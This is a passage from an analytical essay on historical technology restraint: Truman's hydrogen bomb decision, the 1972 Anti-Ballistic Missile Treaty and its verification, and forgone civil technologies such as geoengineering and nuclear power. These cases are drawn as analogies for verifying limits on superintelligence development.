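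McMahon also accused the advisers of contradicting themselves by saying that existing bombs could do the Super's job while calling the Super uniquely terrible. The advisers could reasonably answer, though they did not spell it out, that the Super's extra power could kill a great many people even if it had little military use. By McMahon's own figures, Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, so much of that extra power would be wasted on any Soviet city.

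McMahon pointed out that American cities made better targets than Soviet ones, and the Commission noted that an enemy could deliver a very large bomb by ship. The Super therefore looked more useful against the United States than for it. Matthew Meselson later used similar reasoning to argue that America should want nobody to have biological weapons. McMahon concluded instead that the United States had to get the Super first, because he did not believe the country could stop the Soviet Union from building one.

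The military leaders expected less of the Super than McMahon did. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the advisers that its main value would be psychological. In a memorandum of 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said that it might deter war and would make their plans more flexible. They were much more emphatic that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

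### Truman's decision

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson spoke to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended that Truman go ahead. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* (1982) that the meeting lasted seven minutes and that Truman did not read the supporting analysis. In Bundy's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead."

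Truman's order was narrower than the newspapers made it sound. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) told the Commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. In public, he said he had directed the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). But Acheson understood that there would be heavy pressure to produce the weapon if it proved feasible. By early March, Truman had secretly ordered an all-out effort.

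Nobody knew how to make the weapon until 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that let a small atomic explosion set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. The main tests followed.

| Date | Country | Device | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first full hydrogen device | 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
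| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, which engineers could readily adapt for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on whether the Soviet test of 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that it doesn't. The 1953 device was probably less powerful than the 500-kiloton fission bomb the Americans had already tested.

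### The pledge that nobody offered Stalin

The great advantage of Fermi and Rabi's proposal over Baruch's plan was that it needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The advisers had concluded that nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it, and the Americans had just shown that they could detect a Soviet nuclear test. A country could break the pledge by doing calculations in secret, but it would probably reveal itself before it had a weapon it could trust.

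Bundy argued that the government should have turned this idea into a ban on thermonuclear tests. The ban would have relied on much the same monitoring as the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests. But no official studied the proposal for Truman's three advisers, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further. Truman had to choose between renouncing the weapon unilaterally and trying to build it. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two but should have had a third option.

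At least one politician, McMahon, considered the idea, but he dismissed it as "a mere paper pledge". He said that distant instruments might not pick up the traces of fusion, and that even a clear warning would be useless if the United States had fallen far behind. York's history answers both objections fairly well. York says American scientists would have known at once that the Soviet test of August 1953 was partly thermonuclear.

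York estimates how far behind the United States might have fallen if it had done nothing specifically to build a Super until that test, in August 1953. In reality, the Americans took 33 months from Truman's announcement to Mike. The same schedule, begun in August 1953, would have given them a full hydrogen device in about April 1956. Better computers and continued research on smaller fusion reactions might have brought the date forward to September 1955. If the Soviet Union had still succeeded in November 1955, the Americans would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. Building a large arsenal usually takes several years after a first test, and the United States would have had its atomic bombs in the meantime.

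York thinks that the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer in those circumstances, because Mike showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed and its fallout might have given them clues. The clues probably weren't important. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled collecting fresh snow in the hope of finding debris from Mike, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain. This affects only York's more optimistic scenario, because the worst case already assumes that the Soviet Union would have kept to its actual schedule.

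The pledge would also have needed a definition of a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee wanted to continue work on "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used much more fusion, but it was not a Super. The Soviets could have claimed that the pledge allowed this bomb, and the Americans might well have disagreed.

The historian Barton Bernstein examined a later opportunity in "Crossing the Rubicon" (1989). In 1952 Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, served on a State Department panel. It favoured postponing the Mike test while the government explored a mutual test ban with Moscow. Bush thought this was the last chance, because the first test would prove that the weapon worked. He took the idea to Acheson without success. Robert Lovett, by then Secretary of Defense,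 wanted officials to forget the idea and destroy any papers about it.

The argument that the United States missed an opportunity depends mostly on how little it would have risked by asking. There is much less evidence that Stalin would have agreed. Sakharov, who joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have persuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, to stop. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it.

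Sakharov was a junior physicist at the time and did not know Stalin's private thoughts, but the dates support him. Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began more than a year before the American debate. The formal Soviet order to build one came in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, which may have hastened it.

Sakharov's argument counts most strongly against Oppenheimer and Conant's hope that the Soviet Union might follow an American example. It counts less against a pledge that both sides could check. Stalin might have rejected such a pledge, or accepted it and continued in secret, but he would eventually have needed a test. He died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. York suggests that a delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, though he puts the chance of success at well below even.

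An agreement with Stalin was therefore unlikely. Offering one would probably have been safe militarily but riskier politically. Bundy doubted that any president could have survived the reaction if the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. The Americans who had done most to develop the 1946 plan, including Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, had seen the Soviet Union reject it harshly. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that anything less strict than that plan would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time.

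### What the bomb brought each side

*NSC 68*, a U.S. National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, predicted that getting the hydrogen bomb first would let the United States put more pressure on the Soviet Union, but only "for the time being". It predicted greater pressure on the West, or even an attack, if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

The United States got the hydrogen bomb first, but it seems to have gained little by doing so. Holloway describes how Eisenhower's government hinted at using nuclear weapons to end the Korean War in 1953, but concludes that Stalin's death mattered more. Eisenhower also threatened China in 1955 and 1958 over islands near Taiwan. Both crises ended without an invasion, but Mao seems to have wanted to make a political point more than to take territory.

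The Soviet Union did no better once it had hydrogen bombs. In 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, and in 1961 he set another deadline. The Western powers refused both times, and he did not carry out his threats. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, one of them wrote that he had tried to frighten the Americans but that they "did not take fright".

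None of these episodes separates the effect of hydrogen bombs from that of atomic bombs, but neither side obviously won a concession with the hydrogen bomb that it could not have won with atomic bombs. McMahon's disarming attack never became practical. Although the United States kept a large lead in nuclear forces, Holloway finds that neither side believed it could strike first and escape retaliation.

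The Joint Chiefs may have been right that the weapon would help deter war. After meeting the Soviet leaders at Geneva in 1955, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, concluded that nobody there wanted war, and he credited thermonuclear weapons for this. But if the bomb made both sides more cautious, it benefited both, whereas its supporters had promised an advantage over a rival.

The opponents also misjudged the hydrogen bomb's military value. In 1949 Oppenheimer worried that the Super might be so cumbersome that only an ox cart could deliver it. Later designs were light enough to fit on long-range missiles, which proved more useful than unlimited explosive power. Lighter weapons also made American cities easier to attack. The American stockpile grew from 369 nuclear weapons in 1950 to more than 27,000 in 1962, while the Soviet stockpile reached about 3,300.

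### How far the case supports the claim

The hydrogen bomb is probably the best historical evidence that expected advantage outweighs fear. Some of the most respected scientists in the United States told the government that the bomb might endanger humanity and that the country's large stock of atomic bombs was a substitute. Truman went ahead anyway in 1950, and the United States built the bomb. By contrast, Nixon's officials later gave up biological weapons partly because they had nuclear ones.

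In the seven-minute meeting, however, Truman asked about the Russians, not about what America would gain. The Joint Chiefs, too, were more certain that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable than that an American bomb would be useful. The decision seems to show that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of catastrophe, which is somewhat different from showing that a technology's value makes it hard to forgo. People want a highly valuable technology even when no rival wants it. Fear of a rival would be much weaker if both sides could be sure of each other's restraint, and Truman never tested whether that was possible.

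Very few people took part in the decision, and many of them lacked basic information. George Kennan, the State Department official in charge of long-term planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. A senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, and for nearly three weeks no newspaper followed it up. In *Fateful Decision*, published after Truman's announcement, Oppenheimer (1950) wrote that deciding such questions from secret facts was a grave danger. A public debate might still have ended the same way, since McMahon was hinting at trouble in Congress if Truman refused. But the case is little evidence of what a society does when it can argue openly about such a weapon.

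The feared catastrophe also depended on somebody deciding to use the bomb. Strauss told Truman that the danger lay in "human behavior", not in the weapon's physical nature. Building and testing the bomb did cause some harm. Fallout from the Bravo test, for example, sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But a president could order a hydrogen bomb, intend never to use it, and reasonably hope that owning it would prevent a war.

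In 1942, Teller's first rough calculations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the Earth's crust, a danger that did not depend on anyone's intentions. Better calculations that year removed the worry, so Truman never had to weigh it. Loss of control over a superintelligence would resemble this danger more than the one Truman accepted, because it could destroy the country that built the system even if nobody there meant to use it as a weapon.

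## Missile defence: a possible decisive advantage limited by treaty

A good enough defence against missiles might have let a superpower escape retaliation, which the hydrogen bomb never did. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all of their territory undefended, and the agreement lasted thirty years. This looks like a case of two rivals turning down a decisive strategic advantage, provided they believed they could get one.

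### Why a shield helps the side that strikes first

A missile defence that makes little difference against a full attack can still be decisive for a country that strikes first. Suppose a country can stop 100 warheads and its rival has 1,000. If the rival fires them all, 900 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival has only 100 left to fire back, and the defence stops them all.

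McNamara's (1967) speech *Mutual Deterrence* defined a first-strike capability as the ability to eliminate the other side's second-strike forces. A missile defence could help do this by intercepting any missiles that survived the attack.

American planners worried that the Soviet Union might gain such an advantage. In late 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described a Soviet threat worse than the intelligence agencies expected. If the Soviet Union put six accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles, the number of American Minuteman missiles that could survive an attack might fall from 710 in 1970 to 90 in 1974. An extensive Soviet defence could then shoot down many of the warheads those 90 carried, though the United States would still have its missile submarines.

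### What officials expected in 1966

In December 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked President Lyndon Johnson to defend 25 cities, at a cost of about $10 billion over ten years. According to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting*, they wanted to limit the damage in a war and to keep the favourable balance of power that they thought had helped in the Cuban missile crisis. Johnson asked whether America's position would be better if the Soviet Union did not react. McNamara said it would, but called it "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react.

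McNamara's memorandum estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war in 1976.

| American defence | Soviet response | Deaths if the Soviet Union struck first | Deaths if the United States struck first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 million | 80 million |
| Light (25 cities) | None | 15 million | 15 million |
| Light (25 cities) | 200 more missiles | 90 million | 75 million |
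| Heavy (50 cities) | None | 10 million | 5 million |
| Heavy (50 cities) | 650 more missiles | 75 million | 70 million |

In a nuclear war started by the United States, the heavy defence would have saved 75 million American lives if the Soviet Union had done nothing to counter the defence, and 10 million if it had. McNamara estimated that the system would cost at least $20 billion, and thought the cost would probably reach $40 billion over ten years once work began.

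McNamara concluded that a defence would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". That is a strange way to describe the case in which the Soviet Union struck first, because the heavy defence was estimated to save 25 million people even after a Soviet response. But he also warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack could greatly change the estimates, which depended on the equipment working well.

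### The price of a warhead and the price of stopping it

The common explanation for the treaty, that warheads were cheaper than interceptors, is only partly true. The heavy defence included 7,300 short-range Sprint interceptors for $3.1 billion, or about $425,000 each. In another memorandum to Johnson, McNamara priced a five-year plan for the Minuteman force at $3.6 billion. The plan included 400 missiles with multiple warheads. At three warheads each, they would carry 800 more than if they had one each. Dividing the cost of the whole plan by those 800 gives $4.5 million per extra warhead, which is certainly too high because the money also paid for 600 other missiles.

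On these figures a warhead cost about ten times as much as a Sprint, but the attacker had the advantage of choosing the target. A Sprint could protect only the area within about 25 miles, and the defender had to decide in advance where to put it. If the attacker bought ten more warheads for $45 million and could aim them all at any one of 50 cities, the defender would have to add ten Sprints at every city. Those 500 interceptors would cost about $212 million, even if none missed and no more radars were needed.

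The Americans were also developing a long-range interceptor, Spartan, to reduce this disadvantage. It could reach more than 400 nautical miles, so about a dozen batteries could give the whole country some cover.

McNamara's own comparison was less lopsided than the Sprint example. If Soviet leaders thought being able to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset each dollar of American defence for 25 cents. If they wanted to be able to kill 44 million, it would cost them a dollar, and for 66 million, about $1.67. So the Soviet Union could always restore its deterrent, but sometimes only by spending more than the United States. McNamara's argument rested more on Soviet determination to do so than on the price.

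### From Kosygin's objections to the treaty

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow. At a press conference in London that February, Premier Alexei Kosygin said that defences which deter an attack do not cause arms races but help in "preventing the annihilation of people", according to a news report in the CIA's files. Six days later *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, presented the same remarks as an offer to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons.

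Johnson took McNamara to meet Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. Over lunch McNamara explained to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused", why missile defences were destabilising. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for most of the world's tension and insisted on discussing offensive and defensive weapons together. He was still shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which he thought was a commercial way to look at the matter. He also saw little hope of progress while the Vietnam War continued.

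Kosygin had a reasonable case, because the United States then had more long-range missiles and a limit on defences alone would have protected its lead. But others in Moscow disagreed. In a conversation after Glassboro, recorded in a document from the National Security Archive, the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin indicated that the government had debated the question at length. In July the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership, urging it to accept a joint moratorium on missile defences.

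In September 1967, McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would cancel out a heavy American defence by adding offensive weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). In the same speech he announced a $5 billion "thin" defence against China. A RAND Corporation expert told *Time* that this was really a diplomatic move, because the United States needed something to bargain with.

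Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, redirected the system to protect missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. The Senate spared it that August by a single vote. Formal talks with the Soviet Union opened in November. Its negotiators soon proposed a treaty on defences alone, but Nixon insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

It isn't certain why the Soviet position changed. The American defence had become a real programme, and Soviet leaders may have expected its radars and computers to be better than their own. The Moscow system was also disappointing. McNamara's memorandum put its cost at about $15 million per interceptor, with 96 launchers planned, while the Americans were preparing to add thousands of warheads. American officials also had reasons to settle. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points from May of that year, warned that a race in defences might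 lose political support at home and that the Soviet Union could offset Safeguard anyway.

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reproduces its terms, which allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

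In 1974 the two countries cut the limit to one defended area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota. The House of Representatives voted to close the North Dakota site in October 1975, the day after it became fully operational.

### Fear of the other side's defence

The same kind of fear that had led Truman to build the hydrogen bomb was now a reason to reach an agreement. McNamara had told Johnson that the ability to destroy the Soviet Union after absorbing an attack must be funded before anything else, and that no amount of spending on defence could substitute for it. A government with those priorities loses more from its rival's missile defence than it gains from its own. If both governments have those priorities, both are better off when neither has missile defences than when both do.

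Defences on both sides might even have made a war worse. According to the White House record *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner said they would raise the number of casualties. This could happen if each side built enough extra warheads to overwhelm the other's defence, and the defences then worked less well than expected.

Trager (2022) says in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the power of the powerful. The 1972 treaty doesn't fit that generalisation well, because it restricted the two most powerful countries' use of a technology that both were already deploying.

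### Whether the defences worked well enough to tempt anyone

Perhaps the superpowers gave up very little, because missile defence did not work. Plenty of evidence at the time supported this view. By late 1966, tests of Sprint had produced one complete success, two partial successes and three failures, and Spartan was still being designed. Decoys might fool the radars, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might blind them. Nobody had shown how to program the computers for every situation in a battle that would last minutes. McNamara also pointed out that most of the system the Army wanted in 1959, at a cost of $13 billion to $14 billion, would have had to be replaced almost before it was ready.

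A Soviet defence would have had an equally hard task. McNamara said in 1967 that 400 American weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200, so a defence would have had to stop over four-fifths of them just to reduce the damage to that level.

Yet both governments behaved as if defences might work. The United States spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on devices to help its missiles get past defences, and it developed new missiles partly as a hedge against a large Soviet system. The treaty also covered weapons not yet built, such as interceptors in space, and required discussions about any future defence that used different physical principles. Negotiators would have had little reason to include those provisions if they had thought the technology hopeless.

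Officials seem to have expected a missile defence to work fairly well if the opponent did nothing, but badly if the opponent responded. By the valuations of the time, it was therefore tempting but not overwhelming. Barnett and colleagues could add that it would also have been slow to build. A heavy defence approved in January 1967 would not have been complete until 1975, and the Soviet Union could have watched the Americans build it.

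### The warheads that the same talks did not limit

The negotiators failed to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads. In April 1970 the United States proposed to ban testing and deploying them, but only with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union proposed to ban making and deploying them but not testing, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Neither side accepted the other's offer, and the first American missiles of this kind entered service that June.

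Verification was difficult because a satellite can count missile silos but can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. It probably was not the main obstacle, though, because a country has to flight-test a missile with multiple warheads, and McNamara had expected to detect Soviet tests about two years before deployment. The United States also had a lead it wanted to keep. It conceded in its 1972 talking points that the Soviet Union "can catch up to us" in multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union did so within a few years.

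Multiple warheads were originally justified partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, which the treaty then limited to a token number. Both sides deployed multiple warheads anyway, and each more than doubled its total of strategic warheads during the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

### How the treaty ended

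President Ronald Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation. In March 1983 he asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative explored interceptors and lasers in space, which the treaty barred both sides from deploying. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted the initiative confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. This is good evidence for the view that a decisive technology is hard to give up, since Reagan put a defence that did not yet exist ahead of the largest disarmament deal the two countries had ever discussed. The United States spent about $30 billion on the initiative over a decade without deploying any part of it.

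President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush wanted a national defence against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The day after the United States left, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo and several other new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. The United States then had only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, so Russia was mostly reacting to what the United States might build later.

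In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit as well as on the ground. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and promised to finish it before his term ended. Congress soon provided about $25 billion. In 2026 the orbiting interceptors are still at the prototype stage, and the United States has no defence that could stop a full Russian attack. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads expired in February 2026, so no agreement now limits either country's missile defences or strategic warheads.

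Under the 1972 treaty, both countries limited missile defence but did not forgo it. Each kept the right to a small system and continued research. Still, the treaty lasted 27 years beyond the date by which the Pentagon had expected to complete a heavy defence.

### What inspectors learn

Rivals could avoid the cost of many arms races by agreeing on limits and letting each other verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why rivals seldom do this. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected country, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

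Coe and Vaynman express the temptation to cheat as a formula. Leaving out their discount for future gains and losses, a state has no reason to arm in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The rival always detects a successful effort. G is what the state would gain by arming successfully, k is the cost of trying, and S is the total benefit of the deal to both sides, which is the most the state could lose if the deal collapsed.

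Suppose λ is 10%, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 60. Cheating is then worth 5 on average (0.1 × 60 − 1), so the deal holds if the rival has at least a 44% chance of detecting an unfinished effort. If the prize doubles to 120, cheating is worth 11, and even certain detection can't deter it, because the cheat has only 10 to lose. But if the benefit of avoiding a race also doubles, to 20, a 50% chance of detection is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument from the size of the prize is partly right, because a more valuable technology is harder to limit unless the race for it is also more dangerous.

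The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty mostly avoided the problem of openness because neither side had to admit inspectors. Missile defences need enormous radars that take years to build, so each country could rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide anything from it. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, but the Soviet government defended it for six years before admitting the violation. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable way to expose a much larger violation.

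Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why arms limits are easier to verify for some technologies than for others. Limits work best when observers can easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a closer look reveals many unrelated secrets. They examined 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost never emerged where both problems were present, as with drones and cyber weapons.

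Missile interceptors have no real civilian use, but some of them look like anti-aircraft missiles. In 1966 American intelligence analysts could not agree whether a defence system across the north-western Soviet Union was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both. The treaty dealt with this by banning both sides from testing anti-aircraft missiles against long-range missiles, since each could hope to observe the other's tests. The negotiators did not have to agree on what a weapon was for if they could ban the tests needed to make it useful against long-range missiles.

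### Whether anyone could check AI training

AI in general does badly by both of Vaynman and Volpe's standards. The same model can help an accountant or a military planner, and companies and armed forces use AI for many tasks. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They argue that a superintelligence project would be different because it would need very large data centres that satellites could see, and because no economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist. They also think a treaty could work with far from perfect verification, because each state would have so much to lose from a race. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, S would be very large.

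The argument about data centres was more convincing when few companies were building them. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing. A project to build superintelligence could now look much like a project to build the next commercial model, and might be the same project, since companies sell their most capable systems. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

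Inspecting the inside of data centres would help with this problem but worsen the one Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector with enough access to a data centre might be able to copy an AI model or learn the methods behind it, whereas a missile inspector can't take the missile away. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train frontier models apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. This would protect military secrets but not the model in training, which may be the most valuable secret. They also propose outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring built into the chips.

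Governments could make compliance easier to check by limiting something simpler than superintelligence, such as the total number of advanced chips. That would also restrict ordinary commercial AI, so they would give up far more. They would give up less by banning superintelligence alone, but inspectors would have to know what each large group of chips was training. A limit on the size of training runs falls between the two. As with the rule on testing anti-aircraft missiles, inspectors would need to measure an activity but not judge its purpose. The limit would be useful only while superintelligence required unusually large training runs.

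Timing may be a more serious difficulty. A heavy missile defence would have taken about eight years to build, and McNamara expected two years' warning of Soviet multiple warheads, so either side would have had time to respond after discovering a violation. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive, inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run within weeks.

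## Three civil technologies held back at large economic cost

The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences because each feared what the other might build. People have also held back valuable civil technologies without a threatening rival or a binding treaty. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, examined cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The estimates below come from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

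| Technology | Who mainly held it back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Voters, politicians and safety regulators in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Research ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

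Each range spans a factor of ten. Heninger also made most of these estimates after the event, so they are weaker evidence of what tempted the decision-makers than McNamara's memoranda are for missile defence.

### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo showed that the basic idea works when it released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius over the next two years.

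AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of geoengineering at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The benefit would be avoiding most of the damage from climate change, so the estimate of $1 trillion to $10 trillion depends almost entirely on the size of that damage, which economists dispute. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) uses a figure of around $10 trillion a year but cites another estimate of about twice that. Heninger thinks side effects, such as less solar power and possibly poorer harvests, would cost about $100 billion a year or less.

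The estimate also assumes that geoengineering would work about as well as its supporters hope. A Royal Society report, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Royal Society report geoengineering is a really bad idea* (2025), found robust evidence that a coordinated programme could lower temperatures, but significant uncertainty about how much cooling a given effort would produce.

The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a programme stopped after several decades, the warming it had offset would arrive very quickly. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance of this each year, or about 39% over a century. Geoengineering is still worthwhile in their model under their main assumptions, and starting immediately is the best option they compare. Since no country has started, they suspect that something outside the model is preventing it.

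Heninger's explanation is that opponents stopped the research. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as almost taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. By Heninger's count, researchers proposed two outdoor experiments on spraying particles into the stratosphere between 2010 and early 2023, and neither went ahead. Harvard scientists abandoned one of them in 2024, three years after environmental groups and the indigenous Saami objected to a test flight in Sweden. Governments seem unwilling to deploy a method that scientists have barely tested outdoors, and people oppose the tests partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe.

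AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from all three cases, offers a simpler reason why geoengineering has not been deployed. Geoengineering would take effect within months or years, and warming is not yet very costly, so a government loses little by waiting. If that is right, the world has postponed geoengineering rather than forgone it. But this reason doesn't explain the opposition to small experiments, which would be useful even to a government that planned to wait.

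### Who would gain from cooling the planet

Suppose that cooling the planet costs $10 billion a year and is worth $1 trillion a year to the world. A country that paid the whole cost would break even if it received 1% of the benefit. If it received 2%, it would come out $10 billion ahead each year, and everyone else would receive $980 billion without paying anything.

Heninger's estimate for a large country is also about $10 billion a year. Other actors have even less reason to try geoengineering. A coastal city might lose more to floods than the programme would cost, but it could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10 billion to $25 billion a year, and geoengineering might protect their market by making cuts in fossil fuel use seem less urgent. But the programme could take most of a company's profit, and a public backlash might drive away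 customers.

So the country best placed to provide a benefit of at least $1 trillion would itself gain perhaps $10 billion. It would have to weigh that gain against the diplomatic damage of being blamed for every drought and failed monsoon afterwards.

Heninger's $10 billion may be too low. He bases it on what large countries now spend on climate policy and what they say they gain from it, while the $1 trillion is a forecast for mid-century. Even at the bottom of the range, a country that suffered a tenth of the world's climate damage would gain about $90 billion a year after costs. Getting only a small share of the benefit therefore explains the inaction of cities and oil companies better than the inaction of the United States, China or India.

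Hartzmark and Shue think deployment becomes more likely as warming gets worse, because the method is cheap. A country facing extreme heat might act alone, or its threat to do so might persuade others to join a shared programme first. But the method may be too expensive for some of the countries that need it most, and the countries that can afford it are better able to wait. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), the geoengineering researcher Wake Smith estimates that the airports for a scheme to cool the poles would cost about $15 billion before it began, which only the largest economies could afford. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports research finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

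### Nuclear power

France makes about 70% of its electricity in nuclear reactors, and Italy makes none. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. The United States kept most of its reactors but almost stopped building new ones after the 1970s. All four countries had access to much the same technology, so its value alone can't explain why they made different choices.

In an AI Impacts study of nuclear power, Heninger (2023) estimates the American loss by supposing that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from reactors instead of coal. If nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the country would save $16 billion a year. The switch would also avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and about 20,000 deaths from air pollution.

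The $20 comes from a claim in one of Heninger's sources that nuclear power could cost $30 per megawatt-hour under better regulation, against $50 for coal, rather than from market prices. Another source puts American nuclear power at around $150. Heninger attributes 80% of that, or $120, to construction, and notes that South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much. At South Korean prices, construction would cost $30, for a total of $60, which is slightly below the cheapest coal in the same source and about the same as natural gas. Replacing gas with nuclear power would therefore save almost nothing directly, though it would still avoid about $20 billion in climate damage and 2,000 deaths a year.

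Heninger concludes that the United States forgoes "tens of billions of dollars per year", which is more than the $1 billion to $10 billion in the AI Impacts summary. The summary's range fits Germany and Italy better.

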